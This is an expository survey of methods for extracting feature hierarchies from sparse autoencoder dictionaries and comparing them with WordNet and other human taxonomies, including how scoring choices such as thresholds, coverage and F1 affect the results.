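# Checking feature hierarchies from sparse dictionaries against WordNet and other human taxonomies

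## Sparse dictionaries, feature hierarchies and human taxonomies

Each intermediate layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Activations are hard to interpret because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these elements features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as dogs, weddings or commas.

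A sparse dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, which are hard to use as an unordered list. Researchers have therefore begun to arrange features into hierarchies, with a general feature such as "dog" above specific ones such as "corgi" and "greyhound". WordNet, a human-built database of English that links word senses by is-a relations, already places corgis under dogs and dogs under animals, so comparing a feature hierarchy with WordNet is an obvious way to check it. How much agreement would prove depends on where the features and their hierarchy came from.

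### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the hypothesis that an activation vector x with m entries is a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary of p directions, where p is far larger than m, the directions are nearly orthogonal, and only a few of the weights are nonzero. Because the directions can overlap slightly, a network can represent many more concepts than x has entries.

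An SAE tries to find those directions. Its encoder computes f = σ(Ex + b). The matrix E compares the activation with one pattern per feature, b shifts the results, and σ sets most of them to zero and lets none go negative. The decoder then computes x̂ = Df + c, an attempt to rebuild x. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation strength on this input. A feature fires when its entry is above zero. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

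‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes activation, with λ setting the strength of that penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the activation penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f. For example, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained dictionaries of 6,144 features on image representations of 768 numbers, and a typical dictionary allowed 64 active features per image.

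The training loss doesn't include human concepts such as "dog". A person names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and the name can be wrong. To guard against this, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" only for the idealised concept in the model and calls the dictionary element a "latent". Most other authors use "feature" for the dictionary element.

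*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work on the geometry of concepts. It treats a language model's activation on the word "corgi" as a vector for "dog" plus a vector for whatever sets corgis apart from other dogs, written as "corgi" = "dog" + "corgi | dog". A tidy dictionary would have one feature for each part. Both would fire on "corgi", while on "greyhound" the dog feature would fire without the corgi feature. The usual test for a parent and child feature is therefore that the parent fires whenever the child does.

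### Splitting and absorption

Trained dictionaries are often less tidy than this, largely because training favours sparsity. One distortion is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have a single feature for dogs, while a larger one may have features for corgis, greyhounds and shih-tzus but none for dogs in general. Reconstruction does not get worse, because the direction of each breed feature now contains the dog direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent something new. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

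In feature absorption, the general feature survives but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate feature for that name fired instead.

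Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, also proved that it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let u be the direction for dogs and v the direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. A corgi input is u + v, and an input about any other dog is u. If the dictionary has one feature for u and one for v, both fire at strength 1 on a corgi, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

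If the corgi feature's decoder direction changes to u + v and the dog feature's encoder direction changes to u − v, the dog feature computes (u − v)·(u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0 on a corgi and does not fire. The corgi feature then reconstructs the whole input alone. On a greyhound, the dog feature still fires at 1. Reconstruction remains perfect, and the sparsity penalty for a corgi drops from 2 to 1. If corgis make up 2% of inputs and other dogs 18%, the average penalty falls from 0.22 to 0.20. The penalty also falls steadily along the path from the first dictionary to the second, so training moves the dictionary all the way to full absorption.

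The proof covers only one family of solutions, with exactly orthogonal directions. Chanin and colleagues' simulations relax some of these restrictions. When four artificial features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. When the parent accompanied the child 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the strength of the parent's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever the child was present.

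In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, one feature fires on words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fires instead. Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After the researchers removed only the starts-with-S component from that feature's direction, switching it off made no significant difference. So the model does handle "short" as an S word, and the gap is in the dictionary's starts-with-S feature.

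The word "absorption" also has a nearly opposite meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a parent and its children collapsing into one shared direction, so that the specific features go missing. They ask when this collapse gives a lower loss. Suppose an input contains k children of a family, the child-specific part of each has size α, and each active feature adds a penalty of λ. Coding the children separately gives a loss of kλ, with no error. Coding only the parent gives a loss of λ + α²k, where α²k is the error. The parent alone therefore gives the lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), and never does when only one child is present. Anyone comparing reports of absorption has to check whether the parent or the children disappeared.

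### How researchers obtain a hierarchy

The least intrusive method is to train an ordinary dictionary and infer the hierarchy afterwards from conditional co-activation. For each pair of features, a researcher counts the inputs on which both fire, divides by the number on which the candidate child fires, and draws an edge if the ratio passes a threshold. Grandien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 and weight each input by how strongly the child fires. They leave out features that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, prune small isolated fragments and parents with implausibly many children, and delete any edge between two features that a longer path already connects. The result is a directed acyclic graph, in which a feature can have several parents.

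Testing for co-activation alone accepts some false parent-child pairs. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a feature with no discernible meaning that fired on 20% of all tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), which was enough to make it the apparent parent of most features. A feature for times of day and weekdays also acquired a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a simple classifier to find the direction that best marks the child's inputs, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to point roughly that way. Co-activation also misses true pairs. If a dog feature fires on dogs other than corgis, it never fires together with the corgi feature, so the two are not linked.

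Nested dictionaries encourage a hierarchy during training. Bussmann and colleagues call theirs Matryoshka SAEs, after the Russian dolls. They put the features in a fixed order and ask the SAE to reconstruct the input several times over, from the first m features alone, for a series of growing values of m:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Grandien and colleagues used dictionary sizes of 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144. The early features have to reconstruct the input well without the later ones, which pushes them towards general concepts. This requirement also penalizes absorption. If "dog" is among the first 96 features and "corgi" is not, a dog feature that skips corgis leaves an error that no other feature in the small dictionary can correct. The method orders features roughly from general to specific but does not link children to parents, so the edges still have to come from co-activation.

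When a hierarchy is imposed, the links between parent and child features are built into the dictionary. In the architecture of Muchane and colleagues, every top-level feature has its own small SAE, which works in a low-dimensional subspace. It runs only when the top-level feature fires, and at most one of its sub-features can then fire. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns every feature a parent and sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. During training, it periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated reconstruction error, so the shape of the tree depends partly on where the dictionary still reconstructs poorly. Because a child cannot fire without its parent in either design, perfect co-activation follows from the dictionary's design and is not evidence about the network under study.

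Both designs also give each child feature a single parent, which is awkward for concepts that belong to two categories, as sheepdogs are both dogs and working animals. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each feature zero, one or several parents, depending on the evidence. A proposed set of parents must fire together whenever the child does and match the child's contribution better than rival sets do, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The method uses the resulting graph to guide further training of the dictionary, then infers the graph again. Because it alternates between inferring the hierarchy and imposing it, it is difficult to separate the structure the researchers found from the structure they introduced.

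### What a feature hierarchy can be a fact about

A finished hierarchy may owe its shape to the data, to the dictionary method, to the model or to human language.

A sparse dictionary can display a hierarchy because its inputs are nested, whether or not the network makes any use of that nesting. Photographs and sentences are nested in this way, since every picture of a corgi is a picture of a dog. Bussmann and colleagues, for another purpose, trained a nested SAE on vectors that no neural network had produced. A program generated the vectors from a tree in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, and the SAE recovered the tree's features.

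Different dictionary methods can produce different feature hierarchies from the same model. Using the same representations from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Grandien and colleagues inferred a graph of about 2,100 features from an ordinary dictionary and about 3,300 from a dictionary trained at several levels of sparsity. With matching pursuit, the technique that Costa and colleagues favour, the graph was empty. Its encoder picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, which probably keeps similar features from firing together. The method of Muchane and colleagues, which imposes a tree, produced 361 parents with exactly 16 children each on the same data, as its settings required. Repeating the training from different random starts barely changed the sizes of these graphs, so chance does not explain the differences between methods.

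Human language can influence a model's features through its training. One general feature from CLIP sat above swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the captions, in which the word "pool" links things that look nothing alike. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on a single example. If it is right, the grouping would be marked as a mistake under a taxonomy of word senses, even though it describes CLIP correctly.

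A hierarchy from any of these origins could score high or low against WordNet, so deciding whether a hierarchy belongs to the model requires a definition that does not mention WordNet. A hierarchy belongs to the model if it is present in the model's representations whichever dictionary a researcher uses, and if it shapes the model's behaviour.

The condition about dictionaries requires only that the relation between general and specific recur when the size, architecture and random initialization change, even if the features themselves differ. The definition does not require a uniquely correct dictionary. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether one exists, since SAEs trained independently on the same activations have produced inconsistent features. A gap in one dictionary does not refute the hierarchy either, as the case of "short" shows.

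Testing the condition about behaviour requires intervening on the model, and there is some evidence of this kind. Zhang and colleagues took families of words from WordNet, found a direction for each parent in the small language model Pythia-160m, and added it to the activations partway through the network. This made the model more likely to produce the parent word. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and random directions had a smaller effect. However, the directions for the children shifted the output by the same median amount. The experiment therefore links behaviour to the family as a whole, but does not show that the parent stands above its children. Showing that would require evidence that changing the "dog" direction alters how the model treats every breed, while changing the "corgi" direction doesn't affect how it treats greyhounds.

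## What WordNet and other human taxonomies record, and where they disagree

The word families in that experiment came from WordNet, so the result depends partly on what WordNet's editors counted as a parent. They made those choices to describe English vocabulary, long before anyone used WordNet to score a neural network's features.

### How Miller's group built WordNet

In 1985 a group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University, including George Miller, set out to build a tool for searching a dictionary by concept instead of alphabetically. The tool grew into a separate database, WordNet. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes its basic unit as the synset, a set of words that share one sense and together stand for one concept. The word "board" belongs to both {board, plank} and {board, committee}. A synset doesn't define its concept, because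 the editors assumed that anyone who knows English would recognise the concept from the words.

Hypernym links connect specific synsets to more general ones. The editors placed x below y if native speakers accepted the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y", so maple goes below tree, and tree below plant. They treated the relation as transitive, so a maple is also a plant, and they assumed that a synset inherits whatever is true of the synsets above it. For example, someone who hears that Rex is a collie can infer that Rex has four legs.

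Only the nouns form a deep hierarchy of this kind. Verbs form many small hierarchies with no common root, according to the documentation of Wn, a software library for reading wordnets. Adjectives form clusters around pairs of opposites such as wet and dry, because Miller and colleagues saw no clear meaning in calling one adjective a kind of another. They left out function words such as "the". A comparison with the noun graph therefore leaves out dictionary features that fire on "damp" or "the".

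The top of the noun graph has changed several times. In 1993 there were 25 separate hierarchies, headed by synsets such as animal, artifact, food and motive. Miller thought that anything more general would carry little meaning and doubted that people could agree on words for it. Devitt and Vogel's *The Topology of WordNet* lists nine top nodes in a later version, while American Scientist's *The Web of Words* counts 11 and raises the question of whether such categories are inherent in the language or invented by the lexicographer. Since version 2.1, all other noun synsets have descended from a single one, entity. Miller and Hristea's *WordNet Nouns* attributes this change to requests for an ontology, a formal description of what kinds of things exist, which WordNet's makers had not set out to build. If a feature fires on both food and motives, those concepts have a lowest common ancestor in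 the newer versions but had none in 1993.

Version 2.1 also separated classes from instances. Before that, the editors had recorded "A heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman" with the same kind of link. Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 candidate synsets one at a time and marked 7,671 of them as instances. They agreed that the Bhagavadgita was an instance of a sacred text, but Miller wanted to treat the Bible as a class because WordNet listed versions such as the Vulgate and the King James beneath it. They adopted Miller's view but conceded that the difference might only mean that WordNet's compilers knew more about the Bible than about other sacred texts.

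### Checking the size of the graph

In *The Geometry of Meaning*, which represents WordNet's hierarchy as points in space, Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025) report 82,115 nouns, hierarchies up to 20 levels deep and 2,213 nodes with more than one parent. Other counts support the first figure, though its label needs one correction. The other two figures need more explanation.

The copy of WordNet 3.0's statistics page hosted by Ubuntu lists 82,115 noun synsets and 117,798 distinct noun strings. Another copy of the page, WordNet's *wnstats*, lists 81,426 noun synsets. *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy* (Koeva and Hristov, 2023) reports a count of 82,114 from the database itself, which favours the larger figure.

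The depth of 20 is a count of nodes. A line of code in an answer to the Stack Overflow question *wordnet 3.0 maximum depth of the taxonomy* lists every path from a synset to the root, entity, and returns the length of the longest, which is 20. That count includes both the synset and the root, so the deepest synset is 19 links below entity. Most synsets are much closer to the root. In an older version with 74,488 noun synsets, Devitt and Vogel found an average depth of about 7.

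The counts differ most for nodes with several parents. Koeva and Hristov found 1,421, which is 792 fewer than Anabalón and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Koeva and Hristov counted only links between classes, while the larger figure also includes links from instances. When an instance had several parents, Miller and Hristea kept them all, so Mars is an instance of both a terrestrial planet and a superior planet (one whose orbit lies outside the Earth's). Neither count was designed to test this explanation. Software can also hide whether links from instances are included. Wn, for example, follows both kinds of link when it traces a path upwards.

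Only 1.7% or 2.7% of noun synsets have more than one parent, depending on the count. Many more have multiple routes to the root, because every synset below a node with two parents also has at least two routes. Anabalón and colleagues count 60,591 synsets with a single route and 21,524, about 26%, with two or more, including one with twelve. For example, the parents of "person" are organism and causal agent, so every kind of person, from hatmaker to televangelist, has at least two routes.

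Multiple routes are much rarer among mammals, where only ten of the 1,182 synsets have two routes up to "mammal". The problem would barely affect a study of mammal features, but it would come up throughout a study of occupation features. Anabalón and colleagues dealt with it in the full graph by keeping one route per synset. Turning the graph into a tree this way requires choosing which parent to keep, and a feature that follows the discarded parent will then look wrong.

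### ImageNet, iNaturalist and SUMO

ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, takes its categories from WordNet. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, each a synset. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) builds a class hierarchy from these 1,000 synsets and every synset above them. For example, the class Pembroke corgi is below corgi, which is below dog.

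The ImageNet hierarchy leaves out the rest of WordNet, which changes what it means for a feature to cover a category. Only two kinds of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale, are among the 1,000 classes, so a feature that fires on those two covers "whale" completely, even if it would not fire on a sperm whale. Olson and colleagues caution that the ImageNet hierarchy is not necessarily the most comprehensive or most widely applicable taxonomy of visual concepts.

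For living things, biological classification is an alternative. iNaturalist is an online platform where volunteers upload photographs of organisms and identify the species. It lists each species with its biological ranks, such as genus, family, order and class, so a reference built from the main ranks has the same number of levels for every species. That reference doesn't cover furniture or vehicles, and many of its parent categories have no everyday name.

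In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) instead use three general-purpose formal ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO, as their record of human knowledge. They define P as a parent of C if everything that is a C is also a P. This logical definition is stricter than WordNet's test, which requires only that speakers accept a sentence.

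Changing the reference taxonomy doesn't remove WordNet from the comparison. Schwalbe and colleagues take their candidate names for parent concepts from WordNet because its synsets are already mapped to ontologies such as SUMO. A grouping with no WordNet synset therefore has to take the name of the nearest one. Schwalbe and colleagues adopt the view that an ontology reflects a perspective on its domain, and using three ontologies still helps show whether a score depends on one team's perspective.

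### Defects that affect the scores

Depth in WordNet is uneven. In the 1993 version, the path up from "Shetland pony" runs through pony, horse, equid, odd-toed ungulate and herbivore to mammal, with four more levels above that. Artifacts sometimes go six or seven levels deep, and kinds of person usually three or four. "Mammal" is six links above "Shetland pony" and "artifact" is six links above "roadster", so a score that counts links treats the two distances as equal. But "artifact" is a far broader category than "mammal", since it includes hammers, houses and shirts as well as vehicles.

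WordNet's level of detail also varies by subject. Devitt and Vogel call it "essentially an accident of production", dependent on the lexicographer, the day and the level of interest. They mention that the editors had recently added many concepts related to terrorism. They also compare two Irish towns of similar size. Limerick appears as a port city and as a type of poem, while Drogheda appears only as a battle. In the version they measured, synsets with children had about five direct children on average, but one had 572. How much of a category a feature seems to cover therefore depends partly on how many children the editors gave that category.

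Work on the Princeton database has also largely stopped. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond, who maintain a successor called Open English WordNet, note that version 3.0 came out in 2006 and that the only release since, 3.1 in 2011, was for maintenance. The 2024 edition of Open English WordNet has 120,630 synsets, against 117,791 in Princeton's 3.1, according to the size table on Ecosyste.ms. Two studies that both report agreement with WordNet may therefore have used different graphs.

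Word senses cause a different kind of error, mostly for language models. About 15,900 nouns in WordNet 3.0 have more than one sense, and they average 2.79 senses each. The 1993 version lists eight senses of "case" among the artifacts alone, including a carton, a pillowcase, a suitcase and the frame around a door. A feature that fires on the word "case" in all of these contexts has no single synset to match. A feature that fires on bags and suitcases in general may follow ordinary usage well but still overlap two of the editors' senses.

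In other cases the editors chose a broader sense than speakers usually intend. They put "cat" above both "big cat" and "house cat", although Miller notes that most people think first of the pet. A cat feature that never fires on lions would then look like a case of feature absorption, but it could just match the everyday meaning of the word. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether a lion feature has taken over from the cat feature on lions, or whether the cat feature never had anything to do with them.

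The most serious defect is that "is a" doesn't always mean the same thing. The computer scientist Ronald Brachman made this point about such links in general in 1983. As Koeva and Hristov summarise him, some links connect two general concepts, others connect a general concept to an individual, and each group contains several different relations. WordNet's separation of instances distinguishes the two groups, but not the different relations between general concepts.

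Miller and colleagues traced many of the cases where a WordNet noun has two parents to a conflict between what a thing is made of and what it is for. A ribbon is a strip of cloth and also an adornment, and a cairn is a pile of stones that serves as a marker. They did not settle which description is closer to how people think.

Koeva and Hristov reviewed all 1,421 synsets with several class parents and proposed a more specific relation for many of the extra links. Of the 1,312 links they relabelled, 671 concerned what a thing does or is used for, 529 described a property such as its form or origin, and 112 were part-whole relations. These counts are provisional, because validation was still under way. They also assume that a synset should have only one true parent, which someone who considers a spoon both cutlery and a container would reject. Even so, the counts show that links with the same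 label record different kinds of relation. A feature for adornments would match the functional parent of "ribbon" and miss the structural one, and you could not tell from the score that the model had grouped things by use.

Some WordNet links are redundant. Helium links to both "noble gas" and "chemical element", although "noble gas" is already below "chemical element". Grandien and colleagues delete such shortcuts from their feature graphs. If they compared a cleaned feature graph with an uncleaned WordNet, the feature graph would be penalized for lacking links that add no information.

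### How people sort things

WordNet's makers wanted its structure to reflect human memory, but the evidence that memory works this way is mixed. In a classic 1969 experiment, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian timed how long people took to confirm statements about familiar things. People confirmed "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and took longest to confirm "A canary has skin". Collins and Quillian concluded that people store singing with canaries, flying with birds and skin with animals, and that each step up the hierarchy takes time.

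Later experiments found differences in reaction time that the number of steps cannot explain. People confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", although both are one step below "bird". They also confirm "An animal can move" faster than "An animal has ears", although both properties belong to the same category. Many psychologists concluded that people do not store nouns in an inheritance hierarchy. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy and argued that reaction times may reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean. They may be right, but then reaction times are not evidence for the hierarchy either. WordNet's overall shape is therefore its makers' hypothesis about the mind, and a good match with WordNet cannot by itself confirm that a model organises concepts as people do.

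Even if the hierarchy is right in outline, its levels don't all matter equally to people. Collins and Quillian's experiment used a hierarchy with only "bird" between "canary" and "animal", where WordNet has finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate. A feature hierarchy that went from canary to bird to animal would match the one in the experiment but lack the other three levels.

Psychologists give special standing to a middle level of such hierarchies, which they call the basic level. Miller and colleagues trace the idea to Berlin, Breedlove and Raven, who studied how people classify plants and animals, and credit Eleanor Rosch and colleagues with extending it in 1976. People can list many distinguishing features for a concept at this level, such as "chair". They give short, vague descriptions of the more general "furniture", and for the more specific "kitchen chair" they add little to what they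 listed for "chair". Most of this evidence concerns concrete objects. Miller and colleagues could see no basic level among words for quantities, for example. WordNet doesn't mark the basic level where one exists, so a score that weights all links equally gives "odd-toed ungulate" the same importance as "horse".

People also don't always treat "is a kind of" as transitive. James Hampton reported in 1982 that people will accept that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, yet deny that a car seat is furniture. WordNet's test applies to one link at a time, so both links would pass, and the software would then infer that a car seat is furniture. A furniture feature that doesn't activate on car seats would therefore be counted as wrong, even though it matches the human judgments that the taxonomy is supposed to represent.

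Whether one word is a type of another can also be a matter of degree. HyperLex is a dataset of human ratings of how far one word is a type of another. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) tests its method of representing words both on how well it reconstructs WordNet's links and on how closely it tracks the HyperLex ratings. A method could recover every link from robin and ostrich to bird and still miss that people find a robin the better example. The ratings are an appealing target for sparse dictionaries because features have activation strengths, which could in principle reflect such degrees.

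### Trees in two taxonomies

Everyday English and botany classify some plants differently. Miller and colleagues put oak and maple below "tree", as most speakers would, but point out that botanists have little use for the term because trees include both gymnosperms and angiosperms. Pines and spruces are gymnosperms, which bear seeds without a surrounding fruit, while oaks and maples are angiosperms, or flowering plants, as are daisies and tulips. The line between trees and bushes is also unclear, since a plant that grows tall in one place may stay a bush in a less favourable climate.

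Suppose a researcher tests a dictionary on images of these six plants and finds two features, one that fires on the four trees and one that fires on the four flowering plants. A simple way to score each feature is to find the lowest common ancestor of the plants it fires on, then compute its coverage, the share of the plants under that ancestor on which it fires.

| The feature fires on | Everyday taxonomy | Botanical taxonomy |
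|---|---|---|
| pine, spruce, oak, maple | tree, 4 of 4 | seed plant, 4 of 6 |
| oak, maple, daisy, tulip | plant, 4 of 6 | flowering plant, 4 of 4 |

The first feature scores perfectly against the everyday taxonomy, and the second does so against the botanical taxonomy. Both taxonomies are valid, but the everyday one groups plants by size and shape, which matters to someone looking for shade or timber, while the botanical one groups them by descent.

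WordNet has the same problem with fruit. Its editors put five fruits under both "edible fruit", a culinary category, and "drupe", the botanical term for a fruit with a stone. Keeping both parents lets a feature match either category, but a single tree requires dropping one of them.

Researchers therefore have to choose a reference taxonomy, such as WordNet, a species tree or an ontology, and then a version of it, a set of links and a rule for second parents. In the example of the six plants, the choice of reference alone determines which of two equally consistent features looks like a discovery and which looks like a failure.

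## How features are matched to a taxonomy and how agreement is scored

To match a dictionary's features to a taxonomy, researchers run labelled inputs through the network, decide which labels each feature fires on, find the node that best fits those labels and calculate a score. Each step involves a choice, and these choices can turn a perfect match into a poor one even if the feature stays the same.

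### Choosing labelled inputs

ImageNet is convenient because every photograph is labelled with a WordNet synset. Olson and colleagues used it to study DINOv2, an image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. They trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on each of the model's 40 layers and looked at which ImageNet classes each feature fired on. But each photograph has only one label, so a sofa feature that fires on a photograph of a corgi lying on a sofa will appear to respond to corgis.

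*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) used photographs from iNaturalist and trained a nested dictionary with sizes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536. These sizes follow the number of nodes in the top five levels of the species tree (kingdom, phylum, class, order and family), so the taxonomy influenced the dictionary's shape as well as its score.

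Text rarely comes with labels of this kind. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, built a reference taxonomy to compare language models with versions also trained on images. They started with 1,216 nouns from a set of questions about pictures and annotated each with its WordNet sense. They then rejected hypernyms they judged too abstract, such as "entity" and "conveyance", and placements they found odd, such as "bubble" as a kind of ball, which left 901 nouns. This cleaning is reasonable for comparing two models on the same list, but a score against that list would probably overstate agreement with WordNet as a whole, because the researchers removed the links they found least natural.

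Another difficulty is that language models split some words into several tokens, so it is unclear which token's activations should represent the word. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using only WordNet families whose children are single tokens. Of the 80 families they set aside for their final test, 75 passed their filters at layer 6 but only 41 did at layer 11, so the scores at the two layers cover different sets of concepts.

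### When a feature counts as firing

The simplest rule counts any activation above zero. In a TopK dictionary, whether a feature's activation stays above zero depends on how strongly other features activate, so a weak dog activation may be kept for a plain photograph but set to zero for a crowded one. Grandien and colleagues applied the same limit of 64 active features to every type of dictionary they compared. Some dictionaries had positive activations beyond those 64, and the researchers considered it unclear whether these meant anything.

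Pach and colleagues used a variant, BatchTopK, that limits the number of active features across a batch of images instead of in each image. At test time they replaced the limit with a fixed threshold for each feature, so a feature's firing no longer depended on the others. Two studies that apply sparsity differently at test time can therefore report different firing patterns for similar features.

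Researchers also need a rule for when a feature counts as active on a class, since a feature rarely fires on every photograph of a corgi or on none. They could require it to fire on at least one photograph, on half of them, or above some average strength. Under the one-photograph rule, a single mislabelled photograph is enough to add a class. Olson and colleagues do not state which rule they used. Their formulas take the set of classes on which a feature activates as given.

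Another approach ignores thresholds and uses only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Pach and colleagues used the top 16 images when they compared features with the species tree, and Grandien and colleagues used the top 20 in one of their scores. They chose 20 as a compromise, since a larger set gives steadier estimates but may include images on which the feature is only weakly active. Pach and colleagues point out that no fixed number suits every feature, because some are much more specialised than others. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class on average, so if a dog feature fires most strongly on corgis, its top 16 images could all be corgis, and it would look like a corgi feature.

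Comparing only a few top inputs can also miss real parent-child links. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) compares the top eight inputs of two linked features in a language model and calls the link taxonomic if they share at least four. Of 916 links in one part of its feature graph, 99.6% failed this test. The paper concludes that these links are not taxonomic, which may be right, but the test is also hard for a general feature to pass. If a dog feature's children are corgi, poodle and beagle, and no input is in the top eight for two breeds, the dog feature can share four inputs with at most two of them, so at least one correct link fails. With fifty such children, at least 48 would fail.

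### Height and coverage

Once researchers know which classes a feature fires on, they can look for the matching node. Olson and colleagues use the lowest common ancestor, which they call the lowest common hypernym. Let C be the set of classes on which the feature fires and L(h) the set of all classes under node h, where a class counts as lying under itself. The lowest common ancestor h* is the node with the smallest L(h) that contains all of C. Two scores follow:

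height(C) = (1/|C|) Σ dist(ω, h*), summed over the classes ω in C

coverage(C) = |C| / |L(h*)|

Here |C| is the number of classes in C, and dist counts the links from a class up to h*. Height describes how general the feature is. The second score, which Olson and colleagues call ontological coverage, describes how much of the general concept the feature includes.

Consider a small taxonomy with eight classes:

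- entity
  - animal
    - dog: corgi, poodle, beagle
    - bird: robin, owl
  - vehicle: fire engine, taxi, tram

| The feature fires on | Lowest common ancestor | Coverage | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| corgi, poodle, beagle | dog | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| corgi, poodle, robin | animal | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2 |
| corgi, poodle, beagle, fire engine | entity | 4/8 = 0.5 | (3 + 3 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.75 |
| corgi | corgi | 1/1 = 1 | 0 |

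Adding the fire engine to the feature in the third row moves its lowest common ancestor from dog to entity, which halves its coverage and nearly triples its height, even though most people would describe it as a dog feature with one error. Its coverage is then lower than that of the feature in the second row, which misses a breed of dog and includes a robin.

The corgi feature in the last row has the opposite problem. Like every feature that fires on a single class, it gets a coverage of 1 without grouping anything. Olson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend reading the two scores together, since a height of 0 identifies single-class features. A feature can still easily get full coverage of a small category. For example, this taxonomy has only two birds, so a feature that fires on robin and owl covers them all.

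A feature can fire only on members of a category and still have low coverage. Olson and colleagues found a feature in layer 24 of DINOv2 that fired on seven kinds of bird and nothing else. Its coverage was 0.119, which matches 7 out of 59, so it seems to have missed 52 other kinds of bird. The feature may represent something those seven kinds share, such as a shape or a habitat, for which the taxonomy has no node.

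Height is also ambiguous. If the node above "whale" contains no ImageNet classes besides the two whales, both nodes tie for the smallest L(h). They have the same coverage, but their heights differ by one link. The natural convention is to take the lower node, though the formula doesn't require it. Measuring height also requires a rule for which route to count when a class has several routes upwards.

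Both scores depend on the firing threshold, the minimum share of a class's photographs on which a feature must fire for researchers to count that class. If a feature fires on 90% of corgi photographs, 80% of poodles, 70% of beagles and 10% of fire engines, the threshold determines which of these classes count.

| Minimum share | Classes counted | Coverage | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | corgi, poodle, beagle, fire engine | 0.5 | 2.75 |
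| 50% | corgi, poodle, beagle | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | corgi, poodle | 0.67 | 1 |
| 85% | corgi | 1 | 0 |

Coverage rises, falls and rises again as the threshold increases. Raising the threshold removes errors, but it also removes correct classes until only one is left. Coverage is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and reporting it at several thresholds would be better.

"Coverage" also has other meanings in this literature. Cao and colleagues use "activation coverage" for co-activation between a parent and child feature, which doesn't involve a taxonomy.

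### Allowing for errors

The lowest common ancestor contains every class on which the feature fires, so the feature never fires outside its assigned node. Precision, the share of the feature's firings that fall inside the category, is therefore always 1. Coverage is recall measured over classes, meaning the share of the category's classes on which the feature fires.

The usual way to balance the two is the F1 score:

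F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers can calculate F1 for a feature against every node and keep the highest score. The feature that fires on three dogs and a fire engine has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1 on "dog", which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 on "entity" is 0.67, so the best match is "dog". The feature that fires on corgi, poodle and robin fits "animal" best, with an F1 of 0.75. F1 therefore ranks these two features in the opposite order from coverage, and its ranking is probably closer to the one a person would give.

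*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) says that a dictionary feature recovers a concept if, for some threshold τ, the F1 between "the concept is present" and "the feature's activation is above τ" passes a chosen level. Each feature is therefore scored at its best threshold, which removes an arbitrary choice. But trying many thresholds and taxonomy nodes for thousands of features will produce some good matches by luck. A fair test picks the threshold and node on one set of inputs and calculates F1 on another.

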